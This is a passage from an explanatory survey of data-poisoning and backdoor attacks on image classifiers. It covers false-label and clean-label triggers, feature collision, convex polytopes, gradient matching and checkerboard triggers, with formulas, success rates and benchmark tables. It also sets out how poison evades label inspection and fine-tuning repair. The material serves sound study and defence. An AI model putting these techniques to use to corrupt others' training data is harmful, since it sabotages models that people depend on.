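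Gu and colleagues also tried an all-to-all attack on handwritten digits, in which images with the trigger got the label of the next digit, so a 3 became a 4. The label depended on both the trigger and the digit's shape, so the network had to combine them. It output the attacker's label on 99.4% of test images with the trigger. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) describes triggers that let the attacker choose any target class.

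Abbasi and colleagues describe a 2020 attack in which a separate network generates a different trigger for each image. This defeats defences that look for one shared pattern, but the attack still uses false labels.

### The density-aware attack of 2026

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, also generate a separate trigger for each image and label every poisoned image as the target class. They begin with a formula for what the false labels do to an ideal classifier, one that learns the exact probabilities in its training data. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the data, $p(x)$ the density of clean images at x, and $\tilde p(x)$ the density of images with triggers. If $\mu_{\text{clean}}(x)$ is the probability of the target class in clean data, the poisoned classifier gives that class the probability

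$$\mu_{\text{poison}}(x)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,\mu_{\text{clean}}(x)+\rho\,\tilde p(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x)+\rho\,\tilde p(x)}.$$

If an image x clearly belongs to another class, $\mu_{\text{clean}}(x)$ is zero. When ρ is 1% and images with triggers are as dense at x as clean ones, the target class gets a probability of 1%. The probability rises to about 50% if they are 100 times as dense, and to 99% if they are 10,000 times as dense. With true labels, the term $\rho\,\tilde p(x)$ would disappear from the numerator, and the probability would stay at zero however rare such images were in the clean data.

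The attacker therefore wants images with triggers to lie where clean images are scarce. The attack alternates between estimating the ratio of the two densities and adjusting the trigger generator to move images into sparse regions. It changes each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range.

Wang and colleagues' new attack is not much better than the old ones at planting a trigger. When they poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it worked on 100% of test images. The patch attack from *BadNets* also worked on 100%, and the blended pattern of Chen and colleagues worked on 97.4%. A false label is not always enough, though, since BppAttack, a 2022 method that hides its trigger by rounding pixel values, worked on only 12.8% with the same amount of poison.

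The advantage of the 2026 attack is that it survives an attempt to repair the model by fine-tuning it on a small set of clean images. After this repair, it still worked on 79.4% of test images, while the two attacks from 2017 worked on fewer than 1%. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning has little effect in regions with few clean images. In their abstract, they claim a lead of 50 to 85 percentage points over the best rival after fine-tuning, but in their detailed results on four datasets, the lead ranges from about 30 to nearly 100 points.

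### What an inspector would see

An attacker who gives false labels to 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves 500 mislabelled images for an inspector to find. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the number was closer to 450 because they chose images at random, and about a tenth already belonged to the target class.

The mislabelled images are easier to find than their share of the dataset suggests, because they all have the same label. The target class starts with 5,000 images, so about 8% of the images with that label are now mislabelled. An inspector who looks at 50 images from that class has a 99% chance of seeing at least one false label, compared with about 36% for 50 images from the whole dataset.

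The attack of Chen and colleagues is harder to find by random checks, because its 57 poisoned images are only about 0.01% of the dataset. But the dataset has fewer than 470 images of the average person, so the poison would make up about a tenth of the images under the target's name. An inspector would still have to notice that a stranger in sunglasses is not the person named on the label, which is harder than noticing a truck labelled "airplane".

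## 2017 onward: correctly labelled poison aimed at one input

An inspector who checks labels can catch a truck labelled "airplane", so researchers looked for poison that would pass such a check. Correct labels bring back the problem with the sticker on the speed-limit sign, because a network learns very little from an image it already classifies correctly. The attacker therefore needs images that an honest labeller can label easily but the network has trouble classifying. From 2017, several groups made such images by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Most of their experiments targeted a single input.

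### Small changes chosen with influence functions

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used influence functions to identify the training examples responsible for a model's output. These functions, which come from statistics, estimate how a trained model would change if one training example were given slightly more weight or altered slightly. The estimate does not require retraining the model for each change.

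To attack a target input, they looked for the pixel change that would do the most harm. Let z be a training image with its label, δ a small change to its pixels, and $z_t$ the target input with its true label. With n training examples, the loss on the target changes by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \ell(z)\big]\,\delta .$$

The bracket measures how the pixel change alters this image's contribution to the training gradient. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over all training examples, measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move from their trained values. Its inverse converts the altered gradient into a change in the parameters, and multiplying by the gradient on the left gives the resulting change in loss on the target. The attacker moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the target's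 loss, retrains the model and repeats. Koh and Liang point out that their method is mathematically equivalent to Biggio and colleagues' attack on SVMs, which required visible changes to the images.

Koh and Liang tested their method on a network that classified photographs as dogs or fish. Its layers were pretrained and frozen except the last, which was trained on 900 photographs of each animal. The network classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. Koh and Liang then tried to make it misclassify each of those 591 in a separate attack. Altering one of the 1,800 training photographs was enough for 335 of them, or 57%. Altering two worked for 77%, and altering ten worked for 590 of the 591. Every altered photograph kept its correct label.

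A very small pixel change can have this effect because the network magnifies it. The altered photographs moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixel space, but by about the full average distance when measured in feature space.

The changes were too small for an outsider to deliver. Koh and Liang required each altered image to have the same 8-bit representation as the original. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the two versions would be identical once saved. An attacker would also need the victim's training data to calculate the changes, because H depends on all of it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of what a stranger on the web could do to it. Koh and Liang also expected the attack to get harder as training sets grow.

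The most useful training photographs to alter were those the network classified with the least confidence, since their loss is high even when their labels are correct. One showed both a dog and a fish, and the network gave its label a probability of only 77%, compared with at least 90% for every other training image. Slightly altering that photograph alone changed the network's prediction for 16 of 30 pictures of the first author's dog. But an attacker who submitted such a photograph could not be sure whether it would be labelled as a dog or a fish.

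### One poison that collides with the target

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to give an unambiguous image a high loss. The attacker has never seen the training data but knows the victim's network and its parameters, which is realistic when developers download a public feature extractor.

The method is feature collision, and it starts from an ordinary photograph b of the target class, called the base image. With t for the target input and f(x) for the features of an image x in the layer just before the output, the poison is

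$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is small when the poison is close to the target in feature space, and the second is small when the poison looks like the base image b. The weight β balances the two terms. If β is too low, the labeller may notice something odd, and if it is too high, the poison never gets near the target in feature space. The calculation alternates between moving the poison's features closer to the target's and pulling its pixels back towards b.

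Now suppose that the victim retrains only the last layer. For two classes, this layer gives an image the score $s(x)=w\cdot f(x)+c$ and chooses the target class if the score is positive. The scores of the poison and the target can differ by only so much:

$$|s(p)-s(t)| = |w\cdot(f(p)-f(t))|\ \le\ \|w\|\,\|f(p)-f(t)\| .$$

If w has length 0.5 and the two images are 3 units apart in feature space, their scores differ by at most 1.5. Once training has raised the poison's score to 2, the target's score must be at least 0.5, so the network assigns it to the target class. Training the last layer cannot increase the distance between the two images, because their features are fixed.

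One poison is enough if training raises its score far enough despite all the clean images. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with the same pretrained network and the same dog and fish photographs as Koh and Liang. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison. They repeated the attack for 1,099 target photographs and succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Accuracy on other photographs fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attack still succeeded every time when they limited the change to 2 levels out of 255 per pixel, which an ordinary image file can store. They warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible and depends here on having more weights than examples.

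### Why full training needed fifty poisons and an overlay

When the victim retrains every layer, the features change too. Shafahi and colleagues tested this case with a small CIFAR-10 network, starting from pretrained parameters and training for ten more passes through the data. They made a poison from a photograph of a frog and aimed it at a photograph of an airplane. Before retraining, the poison and the target overlapped in feature space. After retraining, the poison was back among the frogs, the target was still among the airplanes, and the boundary between the classes had hardly moved.

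The poison exploits small flaws in how the early layers process pixels. Training on the label "frog" pushes those layers to correct the flaws, and once they are corrected, the network represents the poison as a frog. Training therefore counteracts the attack unless the early layers are frozen.

To stop the network from learning to separate the poison from the target, Shafahi and colleagues laid a faint copy of the target, at 20% or 30% opacity, over the base image before calculating the poison. Chen and colleagues had blended triggers into images the same way in 2017, but here the attacker adds nothing to the test image. Because the poison now contains some of the target image, the network cannot remove the resemblance by correcting a flaw in its feature extraction.

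A single poison with an overlay was not reliable, because the network could learn some feature that distinguished the poison from the target. The researchers therefore made about 50 poisons from different base images. To keep the target in its true class, the network would have to separate it from all of them, and often it moved the target into the poisons' class instead. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images, they got a network to classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. They also got airplanes classified as frogs, succeeding with 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of those that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The attack needed the overlay, the varied base images and the feature collision together.

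The overlay somewhat weakens the claim that the labels are clean. The authors judge that, with the airplane overlaid at 30% opacity on CIFAR-10's tiny images, an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly still write "frog", but that the airplane becomes noticeable at 50%. They add that the risk of discovery depends on whether an inspector knows the target and sees all the poisons side by side.

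### Surrounding the target

Feature collision relies on knowing the victim's feature space. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, considered an attacker who does not know the victim's network and has to design the poison on surrogate networks. A poison image whose features match the target's in one network may not match them in another. Making them match in many networks at once means matching thousands of numbers, which tends to make the target visible in the poison image. When Zhu and colleagues used photographs of hooks to attack a photograph of a fish, the outline of a fish appeared on the hooks, where a labeller could see it.

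Their solution was to surround the target with poisons instead of placing one on top of it. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the features of k poisons, with weights $c_j$ that are not negative and add up to 1. Because the last layer's score is linear, the target's score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores:

$$s(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,s(p_j).$$

If every poison has a positive score, so does the target, however far away the poisons are. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse: if the target lies outside the shape that the poisons span, called a convex polytope, then some linear classifier labels all the poisons as the attacker wants and still does not put the target in their class. To find the poisons, the attacker minimises the distance between the target and the best weighted average, summed over m surrogates with feature extractors $f_i$:

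$$\min_{\{c_{ij}\},\{p_j\}}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2},$$

while keeping every pixel within a fixed limit of its value in the base image.

In the test, the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisoned images of ships. The attacker wanted the network to classify a particular frog as a ship, and could change each pixel value by at most 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255 if the values run from 0 to 1. When the victim retrained only the last layer, feature collision never succeeded with more than half the frogs on any network, while the polytope attack succeeded with nearly half or more on most networks. When the victim retrained every layer, the polytope attack almost always failed until Zhu and colleagues applied its objective at several depths of the network. It then succeeded more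 than 60% of the time on networks whose architecture was among the surrogates, but seldom worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from the surrogates' designs.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Bullseye Polytope* that this objective is satisfied as soon as the target is barely inside the polytope. If two poisons are at 0 and 10 on a line, a target at 1 lies between them, but it falls outside if the victim's network places it 2 units further to the left. A target at 5 stays between them after any shift of less than 5 units. They therefore fixed all the weights at 1/k, which draws the target to the centre. This raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points when the victim retrained the last layer and by up to 27 when it retrained the whole network. It also made the calculation at least ten times faster, because working out the weights had taken most of the time.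 They tried nine other sets of fixed weights to check that centring the target was what helped, and the more even sets generally did better.

More poison raised the success rate. In shorter runs against last-layer retraining, three poisons in 500 images worked on 28% of targets, five on 42.5% and ten on 57.75%. Allowing larger pixel changes also helped at first. With five poisons, the success rate was 4.5% at a limit of 0.01, 33% at 0.03 and 40% at 0.05, but it was still about 40% at 0.3. The attacker's knowledge of the victim's data mattered more. When the surrogates and the victim's feature extractor were trained on entirely separate images, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

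### Matching gradients instead of features

All these attacks are aimed at a victim who starts from a pretrained network. If the victim trains from random parameters instead, the attacker again faces the two-level problem and has to predict how the poison will affect a whole training run.

MetaPoison, which Huang and colleagues published in 2020, approximates the answer by simulating a few training steps, measuring the result on the target and working backwards through those steps to the poison's pixels. It repeats this with many surrogates, each at a different stage, so that the poison works throughout training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes MetaPoison as the first attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It also estimates that MetaPoison, with 24 surrogates, 60 rounds of improvement and several steps in each round, needs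 about as much computing as 8,900 passes through the training data, which makes it infeasible for much larger datasets.

Their own attack starts from what a false label would do. If the attacker could insert the target t with the false label $y^*$, each training step would include the gradient of the loss on that pair. Call it $g_t=\nabla_\theta\ell(t,y^*)$. Without control of labels, the attacker can still try to produce the same gradient with P altered images that carry their true labels $y_i$:

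$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(t,y^*)\ \approx\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

To see why this helps, take one training step of size α along a gradient g. The parameters move from θ to θ − αg, and for a small step the loss on the target with its false label changes by about

$$-\alpha\,g_t\cdot g = -\alpha\,\|g_t\|\,\|g\|\cos\varphi,$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The loss falls whenever the angle is less than 90 degrees. The victim thus teaches the network the false answer without ever seeing the false label. The clean images contribute to g as well, so the poison also has to outweigh any push they give in the opposite direction.

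Gradients shrink and grow enormously during training, so no fixed set of images can match $g_t$ in size at every stage. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction. They take one trained surrogate, hold its parameters fixed and adjust the pixels to minimise

$$\mathcal{B}=1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},$$

where $g_p$ is the sum of the poisons' gradients. Ignoring size has a price. Suppose $g_t$ is (3, 4), and the attacker can produce either (0.3, 0.4) or (3, 0). The first points exactly the right way and gives $\mathcal{B}=0$, while the second is 53 degrees off and gives $\mathcal{B}=0.4$. But for the same step size, the second lowers the loss on the target more than three times as much, because $g_t\cdot g$ is 9 for it and only 2.5 for the first. Geiping and colleagues found that matching size as well as direction was better for small, thin networks, and this point came up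 again in 2024.

The calculation takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data. The attacker has to know the victim's architecture, but not its starting parameters or the order in which it sees the images. Many developers crop, shift and flip training images at random, so the attacker does the same to the poisons at every step. Geiping and colleagues report that their attack succeeds more often than MetaPoison with a small fraction of the computation.

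They also call it the first poisoning attack to cause a targeted error in modern networks trained from scratch on the whole of ImageNet, whose usual training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In their example, altered photographs of Labradors make the network misclassify an otter. The attack changed 0.1% of the images, by at most 8 levels out of 255 per pixel. All the altered images come from the target class, and 0.1% of the training set is about as many images as an average class contains, so an attacker would have to alter most or all of the Labradors. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget of 1% of the training images is a tenth of the target class.

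### The 2021 benchmark

By 2020, each attack had been tested with a different network, dataset, amount of poison and pixel limit. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues tested them under the same conditions. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 1% of the images by at most 8 levels per pixel. The poison was designed on a ResNet-18 network and tested on three victim networks, only one of which was also a ResNet-18. In *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (2024), Chen, Dutta and colleagues ran a new attack under these conditions and reported its results alongside the earlier ones.

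| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope (Zhu and colleagues) | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew, one surrogate | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.7% |
| Witches' Brew, four surrogates | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.0% |
| New attack of 2024, one surrogate | 52% | 42% | 20% | 38.0% |
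| New attack of 2024, four surrogates | 61% | 57% | 19% | 45.7% |

The success rates of feature collision and the convex polytope dropped the most. Each attack had succeeded about 60% of the time in its own test with every layer retrained, but almost never worked in the benchmark. This is partly because the victims in the original tests started from pretrained networks, so their feature space was mostly settled before they trained on any poison. The benchmark's limit of 8 levels also rules out the overlay that Shafahi and colleagues had needed, since blending in 30% of another image can change a pixel by up to 76 levels. The low rates are consistent with the original results but show that those results depended on favourable conditions.

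The ranking changes with the setting. Aghakhani and colleagues report that their attack had the highest success rate on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, when the victim trained from scratch. It succeeded 44% of the time, 12 points more than Witches' Brew. It also had the highest success rate when the victim retrained only the last layer, the setting they designed it for. They give the benchmark's figure for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 as 26%, slightly below the averages in the table.

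### Other views of the same object

An attacker may know that a camera will photograph a certain stop sign without knowing exactly what the picture will look like. In 2020, Aghakhani and colleagues tested an attack for this situation using photographs of cars on a turntable. They centred the poisons on the average features of several views instead of one. With five views and still only five poisons, the attack worked on about half of the unused angles, over 16 percentage points more than with a single view. The victim in that test retrained only the last layer.

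Chen, Dutta and colleagues tested attacks on victims that train from scratch. The attacker poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16 levels per pixel, twice the benchmark's limit. The targets were unseen views of one car or, in a harder test, unseen birds of one species. Witches' Brew worked on 82% of the car views and 60% of the birds when the victim was a ResNet-18. Its average success rate across four network designs and both kinds of target was 52%. The researchers then multiplied the Witches' Brew loss by the squared distance between the two gradients, so that the attack matched the gradients' size as well as their direction. This raised the average to 73%, and the ResNet-18's overall accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the clean network's.

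The attack therefore carries over to other views, so the attacker need not guess the exact picture. A whole species of bird is close to a subpopulation, and researchers have also aimed gradient matching at clusters of inputs. But success depended heavily on how the victim handled its images. When the attacker wrongly assumed that the victim cropped and flipped them at random, the success rate on the car views fell from 82% to 12% for Witches' Brew and from 90% to 34% for the new attack. If the victim stored its training images as heavily compressed JPEG files, the new attack almost never worked, although the network's accuracy also fell, from 92% to 84%. Cutting the number of brightness levels per pixel reduced the success rate to 2.5% and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

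### Easy and hard targets

Success rates vary widely between targets, even when the average is high. Shafahi and colleagues had already seen this with their least typical airplanes, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the variation on a large scale in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. They used gradient matching to attack 100 photographs of planes from CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training data. They tried to have each photograph misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, and trained eight networks for every combination of photograph and class. The attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but it worked every time in 59% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time in 17%.

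They also looked for a way to tell easy targets from hard ones without running an attack. Their main measure is the share of checks during clean training at which the network classifies the target correctly. For M networks with different random starts, checked after each of N passes through the data, it is

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}.$$

Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is near 1 for an image that every network classifies correctly from early in training. Xu and colleagues ran 72,000 attacks on the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. Among planes, the success rate was 47.28% for the high-EPA group and 93.83% for the low-EPA group. The finished network's confidence is no substitute for EPA. Two groups of planes that it classified with over 99.8% confidence had success rates of 47% and 91%, and they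 differed only in their history during training.

A low EPA can mean that the clean network already misclassifies the image. One of the cars that Xu and colleagues picture had an EPA of 0.03, so the attacker rarely had a correct answer to overturn. The attack still had to produce one particular wrong class, and it did so in 98.6% of trials over all nine wrong classes. It succeeded in 90% of trials on a car with an EPA of 0.68, which the networks usually classified correctly, and in 22% on a car with an EPA of 0.999.

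The amount of poison matters most for the hard targets, as the results for photographs of dogs make clear.

| Share of training images poisoned | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs with high EPA | 26% | 59% | 74% | 96% | 96% |
| Dogs with low EPA | 66% | 95% | 96% | 100% | 99% |

Dogs are an easy class to attack. For a separate group of ten hard targets, raising the share of poison in the training set from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%, so an attacker cannot always compensate for a hard target by adding more poison.

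The class that the attacker wants matters too. For ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% to 93% depending on the target class. To predict this, Xu and colleagues take a clean network, calculate the gradient for the target with the attacker's label and find the smallest single step along it that produces the wrong answer:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\ \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\ell(x_t,y^*))=y^*\}.$$

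A long step means the network has to change a lot, which should make the attack harder. The measure takes about a second to compute for all nine classes. Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest target class for each kind of image. The measure put the two in the right order for eight of the ten kinds, but not for cats and horses.

These predictions work better for extreme cases than for ordinary images. In a random sample of 200 planes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching. EPA failed on TinyImageNet, where gradient matching in one test worked on 25% of the targets predicted to be easiest and 66% of those predicted to be hardest. Xu and colleagues blame the small number of training images per class, which makes the networks' outputs erratic during training.

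### Whether the earlier rates hold

Newer tests confirm that gradient matching works on networks trained from scratch, but the measured success rates vary. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, the rate is 45% in the benchmark, 79% for the planes targeted by Xu and colleagues, and 82% for unseen views of a car under the looser limit on pixel changes. Each test used different targets, and Xu and colleagues report that the choice of targets alone can halve or double the success rate.

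The single colliding poison's 100% success rate has not held in other tests. Xu and colleagues again retrained only the network's last layer, but they used ten classes from CIFAR-10 and poisoned 1% of the images. Feature collision worked on 28.4% of the easy targets and 1.2% of the hard ones, while Bullseye Polytope worked on 94.7% and 49.8%. The clean network classified all of these targets correctly at the end of training.

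Most of the newer tests also let the attacker alter images that are already in the training set, which someone who posts pictures online for a crawler to collect can't do. Shafahi and colleagues added their single poison image to the dog and fish photos, but in the gradient-matching tests the attacker alters existing images. This removes clean images of the target class as it adds poison, and Xu and colleagues consider it notably easier than adding new images.

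## 2018 onward: triggers planted with correct labels

A trigger attack has to teach a network a rule that works on images the attacker has never seen, whereas an attack on a single input only has to teach it one wrong answer. Teaching that rule with correct labels is hard because, as with the sticker on the speed-limit sign, the network can predict the label from the rest of the image without learning the trigger.

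In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry compared attacks that used false and true labels on CIFAR-10. Their trigger was a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels in one corner of the image. About 75 poisoned images with false labels were enough to plant it. When they instead put the pattern on 1,250 correctly labeled images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

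### Making the image harder to learn than the trigger

Turner and colleagues then altered the images before adding the trigger, so that a person could still name the object but a network would struggle to. In the earlier small model of sticker learning, a clear speed-limit sign hardly raises the weight on the sticker, because the network already gives the true label a probability of 0.99. If small changes to the pixels cut that probability to 0.12, the push on the weight grows from 0.01 to 0.88, nearly as strong as with a false label.

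Their first method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic image G(z). The attacker finds the list $z_1$ that best reproduces an image of the target class and the list $z_2$ that best reproduces an image of another class, and then generates an image part of the way between them:

$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1+\tau\,z_2\big).$$

(The paper's formula swaps the two weights, but its pictures match the version given here.) At τ = 0.2, the image has moved a fifth of the way towards the wrong class, and every image the researchers inspected still fitted its label.

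The second method changes the pixels directly. The attacker takes a separately trained surrogate with parameters θ and looks for the small change that most increases its loss on the true label y:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x',y,\theta).$$

Under the chosen limit, each colour value changes by about 5 levels out of 255 on average. The method needed only 75 poisoned images, 1.5% of the target class, to exceed a 50% success rate for half of the ten classes. The attacker knew the victim's architecture and training procedure and had data similar to the victim's. The attack was weaker but could still work when the surrogate model had a different architecture and was trained on another dataset.

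The GAN images worked less well, although they are also hard for networks to classify. Turner and colleagues suggest that these images are blurry, so the network learns to use the trigger only when an image has no other strong features. The directly altered images contain features of a wrong class, and the trigger has to outweigh them, as it must when the attacker later puts it on a clear photograph. Tests with random noise support this explanation, since a little noise on the poisoned images helped the attack, but a lot of noise, which wipes out the features, hurt it.

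The researchers also checked that the network relied on the trigger. Throughout training, the network's loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and high without it.

The corner pattern is easy to see, and random cropping and flipping during training made it useless. The researchers therefore put a fainter version, which changed each pixel by 16 levels, in all four corners. This version needed about 300 poisoned images. Like Chen and colleagues, they tried a stronger pattern at test time, and it worked on nearly all test images wherever the faint one worked on more than 20%.

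### A faint signal across the whole image

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, used a trigger that the network could learn even though the images remained as easy to classify as before. The attacker knows nothing about the network and only needs access to images of the target class. For handwritten digits, the trigger was a brightness ramp that rises by up to 30 levels from left to right. The background of these images is almost uniformly dark, so a network can easily detect the ramp while a person hardly notices it.

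The attack required poisoning a large share of the target digit's training images. With the ramp on 20% of them, or about 1,200 images, it worked on 77% of images of other digits when the target was 2, but on only 23% when the target was 4. Success fell rapidly below 20%. At 40%, the success rates for the four reported targets ranged from 69% to 91%, and a stronger ramp at test time raised them to between 90% and 99%.

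For traffic signs, Barni and colleagues used faint vertical stripes that follow a sine wave, because a ramp would disappear among the details. The network learned to associate the stripes with the target class, but they often changed its prediction only when they were much stronger at test time than in training. The paper's averages for this test cover only the seven easiest classes to attack.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

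In both of these attacks, an inspector who compares the poisoned images might notice that they share a pattern. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, found a way to plant a trigger that never appears in the training data. They adapted feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues had used against single inputs. The attacker pastes the trigger onto an image of the source class to get $\tilde s$, takes an ordinary image b of the target class, and looks for a poison z that resembles b to a person and $\tilde s$ to the network:

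$$\min_z\ \|f(z)-f(\tilde s)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-b\|_\infty<\varepsilon .$$

The limit ε on the change to each pixel was 16 levels. A poison that matches one triggered image in feature space might work only on that image, so the attacker draws new source images at every step and pastes the trigger at random positions. The attacker then pairs each poison with a nearby triggered image in feature space and moves the two closer together.

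The attacker has to know the victim's feature extractor. In the main test, the victim took a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer to distinguish two classes, using 800 clean images of the target class and 100 poisons. A trigger covering less than 2% of the image lowered accuracy on unseen source images from 98.7% to 43.7%, so the attack succeeded on about 56% of them, while accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point. With 1,000 classes instead of two, 400 poisons gave 36% success and 1,000 poisons gave 63%. When the poisons were designed on an earlier layer, success fell from about 50% if the victim retrained one layer to 35% if the victim retrained three.

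Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, extended hidden triggers to networks trained from scratch. They used the gradient matching of Geiping and colleagues, but replaced the gradient for a single target with an average over K images of the source class, each with the trigger pasted on (written $x_k\oplus p$) and paired with the attacker's label $y^*$:

$$g_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_k\oplus p,\;y^*).$$

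The attacker adjusts correctly labelled images of the target class until their combined gradient points in this direction. This worked to some extent, and two additions raised the success rate by more than 250%. First, the attacker poisons the images with the largest gradients, which influence training the most. Second, the attacker retrains the surrogate several times on the unfinished poison, because a surrogate trained only on clean data poorly approximates a network trained on poisoned data.

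On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16 levels per pixel, the attack's success rate was 25% with 50 poisoned images, 50% with 100, 72% with 250 and 85% with 500. The attacker in these tests knew the victim's architecture but not its random starting parameters. Souri and colleagues report that the attack can also succeed when the attacker does not know the architecture.

### Triggers that need only a few images

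Narcissus, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2022, uses a surrogate model to design one fixed pattern that makes any image look more like the target class to a network. The pattern adds to the evidence for the label instead of competing with it. The attacker needs examples of the target class but not the rest of the training data. They reported that poisoning 0.05% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 25 images, was enough to make the trigger work on images from other classes.

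In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived a trigger without a surrogate or any training data. They wanted a pattern that stands out from the variation in natural images. If δ is the pattern and Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how pixels vary together, they measure how much the pattern stands out by

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

The inverse gives more weight to directions in which natural images vary little. A shift of 10 units scores 1 in a direction with a variance of 100, but 100 in a direction with a variance of 1.

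The attacker does not estimate Σ but assumes that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar. The pattern, which brightens or darkens all three colours together, should then differ as much as possible between neighbours. If $g_i$ is its value at pixel i, between −1 and 1, the main quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}}(g_i-g_j)^2 .$$

For a row of four pixels, the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1 scores 4, while +1, −1, +1, −1 scores 12. On a full image, the highest-scoring pattern is a checkerboard of single pixels, alternately brighter and darker. Yang and colleagues tested separately whether a network will learn this pattern from correctly labelled images, because the calculation does not prove that it will.

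They compared it with nine earlier attacks, using the same small numbers of poisoned images. The third column gives the poisoned images as a share of the target class, and the last column gives the best result among the earlier attacks that aim at all source classes and keep to the same pixel limit.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Pixel limit | Checkerboard | Narcissus | Best earlier attack |
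|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 10/255 | 95.7% | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 10/255 | 96.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 | 0.04% | 10/255 | 100% | 8.3% | 47.8% |
| IN-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 520 | 40% | 16/255 | 83.8% | 10.3% | 57.7% |

With 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the attacks of Turner et al., Barni et al. and Souri et al. each succeeded less than 1% of the time. This comparison tests them on a very small budget, and their original papers used more poison or larger pixel changes. On IN-100, an attack that edits visible attributes of the image, with no pixel limit, beat the checkerboard with a 93.4% success rate, but it changed the images much more.

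On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image gave a 74% success rate. Success depended heavily on the pattern. With 20 poisoned images and the same pixel limit, random noise worked on 0.6% of test images, a checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks on 34%, and vertical stripes on 84%.

The attack works less well in some other settings. On IN-100, the poisoned images are a small share of the whole dataset, but the attacker has to alter 520 of the 1,300 images in the target class. With 460 altered images, the success rate fell from 84% to 59%. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer trained from scratch learned the trigger from 20 images in only 36% of cases, compared with 96% for the ResNet-18. Strongly blurring the images reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero, but using larger squares and 100 poisoned images brought it back to 51–71%.

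### Choosing which examples to poison

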